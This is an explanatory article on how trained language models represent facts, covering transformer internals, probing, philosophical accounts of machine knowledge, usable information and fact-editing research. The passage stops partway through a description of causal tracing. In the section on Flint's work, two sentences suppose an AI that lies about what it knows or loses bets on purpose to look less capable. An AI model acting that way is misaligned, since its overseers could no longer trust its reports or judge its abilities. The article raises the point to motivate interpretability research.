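# How trained machine learning models represent knowledge and whether they can act on it

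## What is inside a trained model?

A trained machine learning model is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next example. Nobody enters facts or rules by hand. Yet the finished model may complete sentences about chemistry correctly, play strong chess or write working code, so the parameters must hold something that functions as knowledge. Researchers want to find out what it is and whether models use it when they answer or act.

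Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are programs that continue a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design from 2017 with so few parts that we can explain them all using one example prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

### From a prompt to a probability

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries. A rare word like "Eiffel" usually takes more than one token, but for simplicity this example counts each word as one, so the prompt has eight positions.

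Each token number picks out one row of a table of parameters called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, or list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At this stage the vector for "Tower" does not depend on the word before it, so it would be the same in a sentence about the Tokyo Tower.

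The eight vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the case of GPT-3. Every layer has two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work side by side. For the position of "Tower", a head compares the vector there with the vector at each position up to and including "Tower", and gets a score for each pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then adds up the vectors from those positions in proportion to their weights. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the output of one head at position i is

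output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j ≤ i,

where x(j) is the vector at position j, a(i, j) is the attention weight and W is a matrix of parameters that determines what the head copies. The condition j ≤ i matters a good deal. "Tower" can receive information from "Eiffel", but never from "city", which comes later.

The feed-forward part (papers often call it the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, which typically gives a list four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length:

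FFN(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out.

The entries of the longer list are called neurons. One can think of each neuron as a detector for a pattern in the incoming vector. When the pattern is present, the neuron's value is high, and the layer adds the matching row of W_out to its output. Stanford's *Review of language models*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, estimates that these layers make up about 70% of a language model. Much of the research on how models store and recall facts focuses on them.

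Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step,

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output.

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can ask how much each head or feed-forward layer contributed to the output.

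The model predicts the next word using only the vector at the last position, here the one for "of". Information about the Eiffel Tower can affect the prediction only if attention moves it to that position. After the final layer, another matrix converts the vector at "of" into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries, with scores of 5 for Paris, 2 for London and 1 for Rome. Softmax raises the constant e to each score, which gives about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by their total. The probabilities are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

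The real figure for a nearly identical prompt is close to that. An Alignment Forum post, *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, gave GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and found a probability of about 0.93 for "Paris". Adding random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel" lowered the probability to about 0.1. Some of that fall may come from general disruption, since the noise produces vectors that did not occur in training, but most of the probability of "Paris" evidently depends on that word. To write more than a word, the model picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs again.

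### Parameters, activations and the prompt

The matrices in this account are parameters, which stay the same for every prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion of them. The vectors are activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. If "Space Needle" replaces "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt, the activations change from that position on and the output becomes "Seattle".

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the parameters as a model's long-term memory and the activations as its short-term memory. The comparison holds in one respect. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out, an ordinary conversation does not change the parameters, so the next one starts from exactly the same state. Only further training changes them. Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts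 the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers use example dialogues and ratings of answers to turn the resulting "base model" into an assistant.

A model can get a fact from its parameters, without documents or tools (parametric knowledge), or from the text in its prompt (in-prompt knowledge). The difference is visible only when the two conflict. For example, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts that place Paris in Italy and records whether the model continues with Italy or with France.

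Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran this kind of test on 31 models, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, although the pattern varied a lot between model families. Prompt changes that ought not to matter had the largest effect. In Qwen3-14B, switching from the question format to the opening "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same filler had the opposite effect in several other families.

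Whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt is hardly a stable trait, which limits what a single answer can prove. A model that repeats "London" may still have Warsaw stored in its parameters, or it may have no answer stored. The smaller Pythia models followed false statements about who wrote a book almost every time, but they also failed to name a single author correctly when no false statement was present. Sometimes a model should follow the prompt because what it learned is out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned that Argentina are the football world champions, which stopped being true with the 2026 final.

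### How a property can be a direction

Activations are lists of numbers, but in general there is no reason to expect any particular entry in the list to mean something like "this is in Paris". Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate all the vectors in the residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. The individual entries would all change, so they cannot be what carries the meaning. A rotation preserves the arrangement of the vectors relative to one another, so researchers look for directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which some property varies.

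Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has activations of only two entries, and that four landmarks produce these:

| Landmark | First entry | Second entry | Position along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Louvre | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Space Needle | −3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Tokyo Tower | 2 | −1 | 0.4 |

Adding 0.6 times the first entry to 0.8 times the second separates the Paris landmarks from the others, with a wide gap around 2. Neither entry alone does this, since the Tokyo Tower has a higher first entry than the Louvre, and the Space Needle has a higher second entry than the Eiffel Tower. The pair (0.6, 0.8) is a direction for "is in Paris". A probe is a small classifier that finds such a pair (in practice, thousands of numbers) from labelled examples.

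Researchers can also use the direction to change an activation. Adding four times the direction to the activation for the Space Needle moves it from (−3, 3) to (−0.6, 6.2), which scores 4.6 and lies among the Paris landmarks. A deliberate change like this, made to see whether the model's behaviour changes, is called an intervention. If the model then completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", the direction has some influence on the output. If the completion doesn't change, the probe may have found a pattern that the model doesn't use.

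Moving an activation at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) does not change its score, so a second property can vary independently of the first. An activation with thousands of entries can represent a great many properties this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation could lie far along separate directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" at once.

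Researchers disagree about how much of a model works like this. The idea that networks represent properties as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its appeal to a 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The survey lists directions for sentiment, for the latitude of places and for the relation between a country and its capital. It also lists failures, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which makes sense because the week repeats. One study found a direction for country and capital but none for company and chief executive, a pairing that appears much less often in text. Not every property is a direction, then. There is plenty of evidence that some are,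 but Lee and colleagues stress that finding a direction for one property in one model is little evidence about other properties or models.

Directions can also represent something more abstract than a property of a landmark. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction for the choice between answering from memory and answering from the prompt. Pushing activations along it shifted models between the two answers. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also made models rely more on retrieved documents.

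### Four things that "the model knows" can mean

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. The first kind of knowledge consists of standing in the right relation to a true statement, and the second is the ability to perform an action.

A chess program that plays well but cannot produce a sentence is a natural candidate for knowing how to do something. Most of the argument about language models concerns knowing that something is true, and in that argument "the model knows X" can mean at least four different things. For example, X could be the fact that the Louvre does not open on Tuesdays.

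- The fact is decodable, which means that an outside reader such as a probe can recover it from the activations. While the model processes pairs of museums and weekdays, a probe separates closing days from opening days, and it gets the Louvre right.
- The model gives the fact when asked. To "On which day is the Louvre closed?" it answers "Tuesday".
- The model draws consequences from the fact. A user mentions being in Paris only on Tuesday 8 December 2026, and the model answers that a visit to the Mona Lisa will not be possible.
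- The model acts on the fact. Working as an agent, with access to a calendar and a ticket site, it books the Louvre for another day without a reminder.

A model can represent whether a statement is true and still answer incorrectly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested models on true and false statements, some containing "not". Probes recovered the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers, which suggests that much of the problem was in how the models turned an internal state into an answer.

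In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of them hazardous. Its answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap between what the model represents and what its answers show. The AUROC also probably overstates how much the model represents about danger, because the hazardous and harmless cases came mostly from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that had learned only to tell the two sources apart would score about 0.83, though the actual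 probe did considerably better.

A model that gives a fact when asked may still contradict it when the prompt is reworded, or miss what follows from it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues note in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a rewording of the same sentence with Hamburg. They ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in a simple grid world can fail to use information decodable from their activations to make the right move.

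Correct action is also weak evidence for the other three. An agent might avoid booking the Louvre on a Tuesday, when it is closed, only because the itineraries in its training data rarely put a museum on that day. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore apply several criteria together before calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, cohere with the model's other states, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. They treat each criterion as a matter of degree.

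## When does stored information count as knowledge?

A probe may recover a fact from a model's activations even if the model never uses that fact. But with enough effort, an investigator could recover facts from almost any object, including those that nobody would say have knowledge. Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, took up this problem in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) and a series of follow-up posts. Suppose someone claims that knowledge is building up in one corner of a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Flint wanted a way to test such a claim that refers only to the physical state of the system, because a deceptive AI could lie about what it knows. The test should also distinguish a chemistry textbook from an ordinary rock, and from a camera that has recorded everything in front of it.

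### Four accounts and their counterexamples

The simplest test for whether stored information counts as knowledge is whether it resembles what it describes, but this test is too narrow. By this test, a sailing ship gains knowledge if the marks on a sheet of paper aboard come to match the coastline. The same map stored as a computer file would fail because the charges in the memory cells look nothing like a coast, and the parameters of a language model would fail too.

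Mutual information does without a likeness. It measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out its value. H(Y | X) is the average number still needed once X is known. If an object in the container is equally likely to be in any of eight places, finding it takes three questions. A computer that has located the object with its camera and saved the location therefore has three bits of mutual information with that location, whatever file format it uses.

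However, light from the object also strikes the computer's metal case and disturbs its electrons, so the case carries information about the location too. Flint argues that, by the same reasoning, a rock in orbit acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs from the light that reaches it from Earth. This may be an exaggeration, because countless other influences scramble the traces, and the mutual information shrinks if those influences are unknown. But nobody thinks slightly cleaner traces would give the rock knowledge of human affairs. Conversely, a computer can gain knowledge without gaining mutual information. If it maps its own processor with an electron microscope, it learns something, but its mutual information with itself cannot rise because everything already has perfect mutual information with itself.

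One way to exclude the rock is to count only the information in a digital abstraction layer. Such a layer sorts a system's microscopic states into groups so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be in countless arrangements, but the computer's next step depends only on whether each cell is "high" or "low". The four bases of DNA form another such layer, but the stray marks that light leaves on a rock do not.

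If we judged knowledge only by the amount of information stored, a camera that saves every frame would rank above a computer that has turned the same frames into a compact model of the room and then deleted them, although the computer seems to have gained knowledge in the process. The same problem arises with language models. A disk with the training text on it carries at least as much information about the world as the parameters a computer calculated from that text, because no calculation on data can increase their mutual information with the thing they describe (a theorem called the data processing inequality). Yet only the parameters can produce an answer to a question.

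Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, therefore looked at behaviour instead of information. One example is a computer-driven go-kart that films the track and plans its line through a right-hand bend. If a left-hand bend instantly replaces the right-hand one as the kart enters, the kart will take the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally, because it is already set up to turn right. A cruder kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects, will do no worse than usual. The loss of performance across many such swaps measures how much a kart had learned about its surroundings. The crude kart scores zero even if it carries a hard drive full of sensor recordings, which seems right.

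The sailing ship is again the counterexample. Its crew draws an accurate map, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on it, so on this account the ship never gained any knowledge.

A comment by johnswentworth on Flint's post suggests a way around this. An agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, but must choose the same action for any two states it can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike. A note giving their composition makes it possible for him to treat them differently, even if he ignores it. If knowledge consists in the choices that become available, the crew had knowledge until the ship sank.

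### Readiness for action

Some readers thought Flint had given up on mutual information too early. One commenter, duck_master, accepted that the rock knows about human affairs when viewed particle by particle, but said that it knows only about its own composition and history when viewed as a lump with some visible cracks.

Flint replied with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If the vacuum had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, its owner might well want to switch it off. Some stored videos of the household would be less worrying, even if a patient analyst could work out the same psychology from them. Flint calls what the videos lack "action-readiness", and applies the word "knowledge" only to what is both informative and ready for action.

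For abstract facts, duck_master suggested a different test, based on what an agent answers or would bet. For example, duck_master did not know the product of 384,384 and 20,201 before using a calculator, even though the two numbers determine it. Flint agreed that bets are a good measure when they can be trusted. But an AI trying to appear less capable could lose bets on purpose, so Flint still hoped for a method that examines the AI's internals directly.

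The two came closer to agreement in a later comment, where duck_master described knowledge as actionable if its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on. A computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes (codes computed from the data that nobody can feasibly reverse) would have information but no actionable knowledge. Simplicity can't be the whole answer, though, because a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is far more useful than notches in a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights, even though the notches are about as simple as a representation can be.

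A better repair takes into account the effort of extraction. It measures how many questions about a subject an initially ignorant observer can answer by studying the object, given a limit on how much work the observer may do. For chemistry, the object might be a textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw measurements behind the papers, or the laboratory equipment that produced the measurements. Under a tight limit, the observer can answer the most questions by studying the textbook. The equipment could in principle let the observer answer more, but only after years of experiments. If there is no limit, the equipment therefore ranks highest, and the rock may again rival it.

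It matters whether the limit applies to a program's length or its running time. Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, proposed measuring how much an object shortens the shortest program that outputs the right answer. Thompson soon had doubts, because a short program can take impractically long to run, as in the case of an encrypted file with a short key.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already given the idea a precise form. They consider an observer who can use only certain prediction rules, and they write V for the set of those rules. A rule f takes an observation x and gives a probability, f[x](y), to each possible value y. If the true value got probability p, the rule pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits, which is 0 for certainty, 1 for a probability of 50% and 2 for 25%. Then

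H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve when it sees X,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the rule sees nothing. The usable information is the reduction in penalty that X makes possible for this observer. It is never negative, since Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore X. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

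A small example shows how far the two can come apart. Let Y be a fair coin, written as 0 or 1, and let a be a second, independent coin. The observer sees a and also b = a XOR Y, which equals a if Y is 0 and the opposite of a if Y is 1. All four cases are equally likely:

| a | b | Y | Probability of the true Y, cautious linear rule | Probability of the true Y, bold linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
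| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 5% |

Y is 1 exactly when a and b differ, so anyone who sees both and can compare them knows Y for certain. The mutual information between the pair (a, b) and Y is 1 bit.

A linear reader calculates a score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability that Y is 1. It needs high scores in the two middle rows and low scores in the two outer rows. But the scores in each pair of rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so raising the total for one pair raises the total for the other. Because a confident mistake increases the penalty more than a confident success reduces it, the linear reader does best by answering 50% every time. Its penalty is then 1 bit per case, the same as it would be with no input, so the usable information is 0.

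The bold rule in the table has w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1. It favours the right answer in three rows out of four, but its penalty on the last row is so large that the average is about 1.44 bits. A linear probe can therefore be right 75% of the time about a property on which it has no usable information in this sense, so reporting only accuracy can be misleading.

If a linear reader also receives the product of a and b, its predictions can come arbitrarily close to certainty, because Y = a + b − 2ab. The usable information is then 1 bit. A single neuron can supply the product by calculating a + b − 1 and replacing negative results with 0, which gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A feed-forward layer with this neuron therefore makes Y available to a linear reader without any new observation.

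Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a program that reads ordinary language can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption creates usable information, and so does the training that turns text on a disk into parameters a model can use to answer questions. The data processing inequality, which holds for mutual information, therefore doesn't hold for the information a limited observer can use.

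Whether information in a trained model is decodable depends on the probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it, because it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form. To estimate the usable information, researchers can train a probe of a chosen kind and measure its loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become accurate with enough data, as long as the set of rules the probe can learn is not too complex. However, this result applies only to the probe, and the model's later layers may fail to extract information that the probe can, or may use information that the probe can't extract.

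Defining knowledge as usable information handles most of the earlier counterexamples. For a human observer, the rock contains almost no usable information, and the map contains plenty until the ship sinks. But this definition also makes knowledge relative to an observer and a question. Flint was reluctant to accept this, and asked whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact whose inscriptions any intelligent species could decode. One possible answer is that the artefact has usable information for a much wider range of observers, which is an objective fact about it even though each measurement is relative to one observer.

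### How much structure there is to learn

We still need to distinguish the notches in the wood, which help predict only the moon, from the textbook of mechanics, which helps predict almost anything that moves. Usable information is measured for one target Y at a time, so it doesn't give a single figure for this difference.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do without a target. They ask how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Suppose one wants to transmit a dataset X in as few bits as possible. One can send a program P that predicts the data, and then send whatever the program failed to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that makes the total

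|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

as small as possible, where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data. The other part, the bits needed to correct its predictions, is the time-bounded entropy.

A million coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives heads and tails equal chances. The sequence 010101… has little of either. For data with high epiplexity, the best program is a long one that encodes many regularities.

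Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the epiplexity from training. The estimate is roughly the area between the loss curve and the final loss. As an invented example, suppose a network's loss is 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits on five successive examples, and the finished network's loss would be 3 bits on each. The excess is 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 bits, which is an estimate of how much information the network absorbed. On random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is 0. This shortcut is not rigorous, and a more careful method usually gives values several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

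One experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity, which measures how much a model can learn from the data, was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither the length of the program that generates the data nor the computation it uses determines how much a model can learn.

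The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Ordinary mutual information and entropy do not depend on the order, but measured epiplexity was higher with the position first, where the model has to work out how the game could have led there. After further training on two new tasks, the models that had seen the position first were no better at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The improvement on one of the two tasks is some evidence that epiplexity measures something reusable.

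Usable information measures only how well a learner can predict, while epiplexity also measures what the learner has built. Epiplexity limits the time for both training and running the result. The limit on training matters because a set of rules V may contain an excellent rule that no feasible amount of training would find.

However, more epiplexity doesn't always mean a more capable learner. In another test with rule 54, epiplexity rose with computing power and then dropped abruptly, probably because a model with enough power could simulate the automaton step by step and no longer needed learned shortcuts. Epiplexity also doesn't depend on whether the information is true, so a large and consistent body of astrology would have a good deal of structure for a model to learn.

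### Truth, justification and luck

Philosophers have usually included truth in the definition of knowledge. On the classical view, which goes back to Plato, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Gettier cases are counterexamples to this view. For example, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock. The belief is true, and trusting a clock is reasonable, but the person was right only by luck.

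A language model could be in a similar position if its only source for the Louvre's closing day was a travel blog whose author made up its details and happened to pick the right day. The model would give the correct answer every time, and no test of its accuracy would reveal the problem.

Philosophers have proposed many extra conditions to exclude such cases. Some require that the belief come from a reliable process, some that it be causally connected to the fact, and some that the person would not have held it if it were false. All of these conditions have met further counterexamples. They are still useful for studying trained models, because researchers can test some of them in ways that are impossible with people. Researchers can trace which documents affected an answer, or train two small models on texts that differ in a single fact and see whether their answers differ accordingly. If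 both models gave the same answer, they would fail the third condition, because their answer would not depend on the fact.

Belief is harder to establish, and the criteria for it in models need separate evidence. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) doubts that the classical definition fits them at all. Broersen argues that believing something means committing to it despite uncertainty, and it is hard to see what in a language model would count as such a commitment.

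Fierro and colleagues, who use the example of a footballer at Inter Miami, are more willing to turn philosophers' definitions of knowledge into tests. One definition requires true beliefs and the beliefs that follow from them, but no justification. A model that names the club but says the player lives in another country fails this test. Other definitions require a justification, a good way of forming beliefs, or successful prediction. The same model can pass some of these tests and fail others, so the claim that it "knows" the club is hard to confirm or refute without a stated definition.

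The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim (2024) distinguish two kinds of knowledge. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which a system gains by learning to produce the next word. "Worldly knowledge", the ordinary human kind, involves a structured model of how things in the world behave. Correct answers are enough to show instrumental knowledge, but for worldly knowledge one would also want evidence of an internal model that gives the right results in situations unlike the training text. Failures after small changes to a familiar situation would count against worldly knowledge.

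### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for a kind of knowledge that requires less than belief but more than behaviour that conforms to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because it stores statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looks them up. Other systems may merely conform to a rule. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may be using their ears or their pupils, and on ordinary photographs its answers would be the same either way. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 about the grammar that speakers supposedly know. The problem is to explain what makes one set of rules guide the behaviour when many sets fit it and nobody has written any of them down.

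Martin Davies answered this question in 1990 with an account of tacit knowledge that sets three conditions. Budding explains them using the example of a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they are about landmarks and cities.
- **Causal systematicity:** where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower should reach "Paris" by way of the same component.
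- **Syntactic structure:** inputs with a similar meaning have some property in common that leads the system to process them with that component.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers, but it would fail the condition of causal systematicity. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of network by intervening on them. Altering the shared component should change the answers to all sentences about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised entry should change only one answer.

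Davies thought that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. In the networks of the time, the pattern of activation for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" could differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there was no common property for a mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that Davies's account doesn't require identical patterns. In a transformer, inputs with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and this can be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

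The reply is plausible, but its emphasis on the embedding layer is slightly misplaced. Token vectors in that layer don't yet depend on the surrounding words, so Davies's original condition already holds for single words. The model has to treat different descriptions of the Eiffel Tower alike in the later layers, and closeness between vectors would have to make that possible there.

The main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Budding points out that the change carried over to rewordings, and that the model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Both results are to be expected from a shared component. An edit that affected only the exact sentence would have been evidence against a shared component, and so is a model's answer about Germany's capital changing with the wording. A model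 may well have tacit knowledge of some facts but not others.

Some philosophers object to calling this knowledge, because a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, and because such a state, unlike a belief, is available for only a few purposes. Budding does not take up this dispute. Davies's conditions also do not require the content to be true. The edited model, which places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, satisfies them as well as the original model, which placed it in Paris. The account describes how content guides behaviour, and one has to check separately whether the content is correct.

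### The argument for a permanent disconnect

Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge in a practical sense, much as a book does, and that their answers show what they know, but argues that they don't base their behaviour on this knowledge. For example, a chatbot might say it will argue for a point and then say things that undermine it. People do this too, but Broersen holds that in chatbots the disconnect between knowledge and behaviour is fundamental, that more data and training will not remove it, and that it causes their false statements.

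The argument rests on how language models learn. Broersen arranges the patterns in text in a hierarchy, from spelling and grammar through truth and logic to rational, social and ethical behaviour. A model can learn all of these patterns because they are all regularities in sequences of tokens. But this means that a model learns to state facts and to behave sensibly in the same way, and according to Broersen the training technique provides no way to make the behaviour follow from the facts.

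The Eiffel Tower edit is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. A single change to the model's parameters altered both its answer about the tower's location and its account of a walk through the city, so the two had a common cause. Broersen could respond that the account of the walk is just another answer. A better test would involve a decision, such as whether an agent enters passwords on a website. Researchers could alter the underlying model's representation of the site's safety and see whether the agent stops entering passwords there. If the model's answers about the site changed but the agent's behavior did not, that would support Broersen.

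The claim that the gap between stated knowledge and conduct is permanent has to be tested differently, by comparing models with more and less training. Laubrock's finding that post-training corrected answers to negated statements is suggestive evidence against it, since the truth of those statements was already decodable before post-training. The finding doesn't directly refute Broersen, who counts only what the answers display as knowledge, not internal states that never reached them. The claim would be refuted if the gap shrank steadily with training and eventually closed, including in situations that the training did not cover.

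Broersen argues that the techniques developers have added to make chatbots behave more ethically do nothing about the disconnect and can make it worse. One could test this by training a model only on questions and answers about honesty, then giving it tasks that don't mention honesty and in which lying would help.

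## How does a language model store and recall a fact?

The editing method of Meng and colleagues changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. They chose a feed-forward layer because earlier work had suggested that these layers act as a memory. Later experiments traced, through the whole model, how it gets from a subject such as the Eiffel Tower to an attribute such as Paris. Their results agree on much of the sequence of steps but less on which parameters store the fact.

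### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the calculation in a feed-forward layer is almost the same as looking something up in a memory. With K and V for the layer's two matrices, they write it as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The product x · Kᵀ compares the input with every key and gives one number per key. The function f replaces negative numbers with 0. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's number and adds up the results. In this reading, a neuron is one key together with its value.

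As an example with invented numbers, let the keys be k₁ = (1, −0.5) and k₂ = (−0.5, 1). Let the values be v₁ = (2, 0), which raises the score of "Paris", and v₂ = (0, 2), which raises the score of "Seattle".

| Input | Match with k₁ | Match with k₂ | After f | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (3, 1) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 and 0 | (5, 0) |
| Space Needle (1, 3) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 and 2.5 | (0, 5) |
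| Something in between (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | (2, 2) |

Unlike a database lookup, this one allows partial matches. The last input matches both keys a little, so the layer returns a mixture of both values. If we changed v₁ to (0, 2), the layer would return Seattle for the Eiffel Tower, and its output for the Space Needle would stay the same.

Geva and colleagues studied what real keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", and more often about meaning in the upper layers, such as text about television shows.

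The evidence about values is weaker. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix gives a score for each possible next word. In the upper layers, the top-scoring word for up to 3.5% of values was exactly the word that followed the best-matching sentence beginning. Guessing would achieve 0.0004%, so the link is real, but the test did not find it for the great majority of neurons. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single value in it. We should therefore not expect one neuron to hold the location of the Eiffel Tower.

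Newer models use a slightly different layer, in which a third matrix supplies an extra factor gᵢ for every neuron:

FF(x) = Σ (x · gᵢ) · Swish(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ,

where Swish is a smooth relative of the function f above. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the key-value reading to models of this kind, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They compared the neurons with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split activations into interpretable parts. The two did about equally well on most tests. In one of them, which measures how well a few neurons predict properties of a text, Gemma's neurons scored 0.83 and the autoencoder 0.85. But a transformer with random parameters scored 0.80, so a good score on this test says little about stored knowledge.

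### Causal tracing

Patterns that humans recognise do not prove that a layer matters for recalling a particular fact. To test that, Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model many times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
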